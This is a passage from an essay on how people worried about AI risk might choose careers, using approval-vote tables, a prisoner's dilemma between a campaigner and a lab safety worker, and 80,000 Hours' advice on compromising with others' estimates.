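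They suggested that the group could vote and follow the majority. The table shows how the danger falls as more of the ten people must approve. The last column is for a good but unpopular act, which each person has only a 30% chance of recognising as good.

| People who must approve | Chance that a harmful act goes ahead | Chance that a good but unpopular act goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 97% |
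| 2 | 26% | 85% |
| 3 | 7% | 62% |
| 6 | 0.01% | 5% |

A majority vote stops nearly all the harmful acts, but also 95% of the good ones that few people appreciate. Requiring three approvals is a better compromise in this example unless the harm is very severe. A community that required every newcomer to win a majority vote would probably never start work on a neglected strategy.

Taking a job is usually much less dangerous than publishing the virus. One scientist who publishes it does all the harm, and nobody can take it back. If ten people each have a 10% chance of wrongly accepting a harmful job, on average one of them will, and the harm is a tenth of what it would be if they all did. Anyone who realises the mistake can also resign.

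Some acts within a job are closer to publishing the virus. Ruth could release a monitoring method that also makes training far cheaper, or a campaigner could organise a stunt that turns a whole political party against a halt. An enhancement researcher could edit embryos before the method was safe and cause a backlash against the whole field. Founding a new AI company is another such act, since it can start a race that the founder can't stop. Anyone considering an act like these should first ask several people outside their own strategy and be reluctant to go ahead if most object.

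80,000 Hours suggests avoiding actions that a significant number of others think are harmful, unless there are very strong reasons to take them. For risky actions, it suggests going with the median view. If people applied this advice strictly to careers, nobody could take any of the three jobs, because plenty of people object to each, and the race would continue even if everyone turned them down.

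Even for an ordinary job, being the only person in favour is a warning. Suppose Ruth and nine others each consider an unusual project, and only Ruth approves it. As in the table, each has a 30% chance of approving it if it is good and a 10% chance if it is harmful. Ruth's approval triples the odds that it is good, but the nine refusals together cut those odds to about a tenth, leaving roughly a third of the original odds. If she began with even odds, she should now think the project is 24% likely to be good. The nine refusals are much weaker evidence if those people were copying one another.

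### Trading with someone whose work seems harmful

Leila and Tom, who considered swapping jobs, each thought the other's work did at least some good. People who think each other's work is harmful can have even more to gain from a deal. Ann campaigns for a halt and Bo works on safety at a lab. Each values their own work at +1 and the other's at −1, so each thinks the total is 0 and the world would be no worse if they both stopped working.

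Suppose Ann and Bo each value a third project at 0.6 per worker. If both switch to it, each counts a total of 1.2. The table gives Ann's total first, then Bo's.

| | Bo stays in the lab | Bo switches |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stays in the campaign | 0, 0 | 1.6, −0.4 |
| Ann switches | −0.4, 1.6 | 1.2, 1.2 |

If Bo switches, Ann gets 1.6 by staying and only 1.2 by joining him. If he doesn't, she gets 0 by staying and −0.4 by switching. Staying leaves her 0.4 better off whatever he does, and the same is true for him, so they both stay and get 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

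The more harmful two people think each other's work is, the less valuable a shared project has to be for both to gain by switching to it. Both gain if twice the project's value per worker is more than 1 plus the value each places on the other's work. If they value each other's work at −1, the project only has to be worth more than 0 per worker. If they think the other's work is merely useless, it must be worth more than 0.5, and if they value it at 0.5, more than 0.75.

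The forum post and 80,000 Hours disagree about lab jobs, but both recommend several of the same alternatives, including METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research and government institutes that test AI. Outside evaluation is a plausible shared project for Ann and Bo, because a halt would need inspectors and a lab that wants to be careful needs its rivals to be careful too. Benton, who left Anthropic to join METR, argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. If so, Bo might do more as an evaluator who affects all the companies than as an employee who improves one.

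Ann and Bo can keep their deal more easily if they expect it to continue. In tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in 1980, computer programs repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma against one another. The most successful program, tit for tat, cooperated at first and then copied its opponent's last move. Suppose Ann and Bo agree that if either breaks the deal, both will go back to their old work for good. Ann would gain 0.4 in the year she broke it and lose 1.2 in every later year it would have lasted. She would do better to keep the deal if, each year, it had more than a one in four chance of lasting another year.

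People can't change careers every year, so Ann and Bo could start by spending one day a week on the shared project and add time as they come to trust each other. They must also consider who would replace them. If the lab hires someone 80% as good as Bo while Ann's small campaign can't replace her, Ann's total falls from 1.2 to 0.4 and Bo's rises to 2. She still gains, but she might reasonably ask for more, such as a donation from Bo to her old group.

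### Two reasons to compromise

People can also compromise without making a deal. In Todd's example, from 80,000 Hours, one person thinks two options are about equally good, while others think one of them is much better. Here, Ruth is in that person's position.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's estimate | 10 | 11 |
| Others' estimate | 30 | 10 |

Alone, Ruth would choose B. 80,000 Hours advises her to choose A, for two reasons that are easy to confuse.

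Others may be right. If Ruth gives their estimate a weight of *w* and her own a weight of 1 − *w*, A is worth 10 + 20*w* and B is worth 11 − *w*. A is better when *w* is more than 1/21, or about 5%. She should then choose A even if nobody finds out, because she would expect it to do more good.

Ruth may also gain from cooperating, even if she is sure she is right or if they disagree about values instead of facts. If she chooses A, she loses one unit by her own estimate and the others gain 20 by theirs. They could easily do something in return that she values at more than one unit and still be better off. She could negotiate this in advance, but 80,000 Hours thinks it is often better just to choose A and rely on the goodwill it creates.

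These reasons apply in different circumstances. If the others are campaigners who all learned their views from the same writer, their estimate is weaker evidence, but they can still return a favour. If they are strangers who will never hear of Ruth's choice, she can't expect anything back, but they may still know something she doesn't. If her 10 and 11 are all-things-considered estimates, they already include the others' opinions, so only the hope of cooperation gives her a reason to choose A.

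Ruth also gives up more by compromising when her own estimates for A and B are far apart. If she valued B at 100 instead of 11, she would have to give the others' estimate a weight of more than 82% before A looked better. To make up for the 90 units she would lose, the others would have to offer her a favour larger than most people could arrange.
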